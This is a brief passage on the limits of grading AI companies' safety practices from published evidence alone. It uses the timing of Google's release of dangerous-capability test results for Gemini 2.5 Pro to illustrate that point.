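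The biggest difficulty is that the experts can grade only what they can see. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing may get the same grade as one that doesn't test. On 27 April 2025, experts relying on published evidence could not have given Google any credit for the results of its dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A day later, they could have given it credit for pages of results, although the model had not changed.
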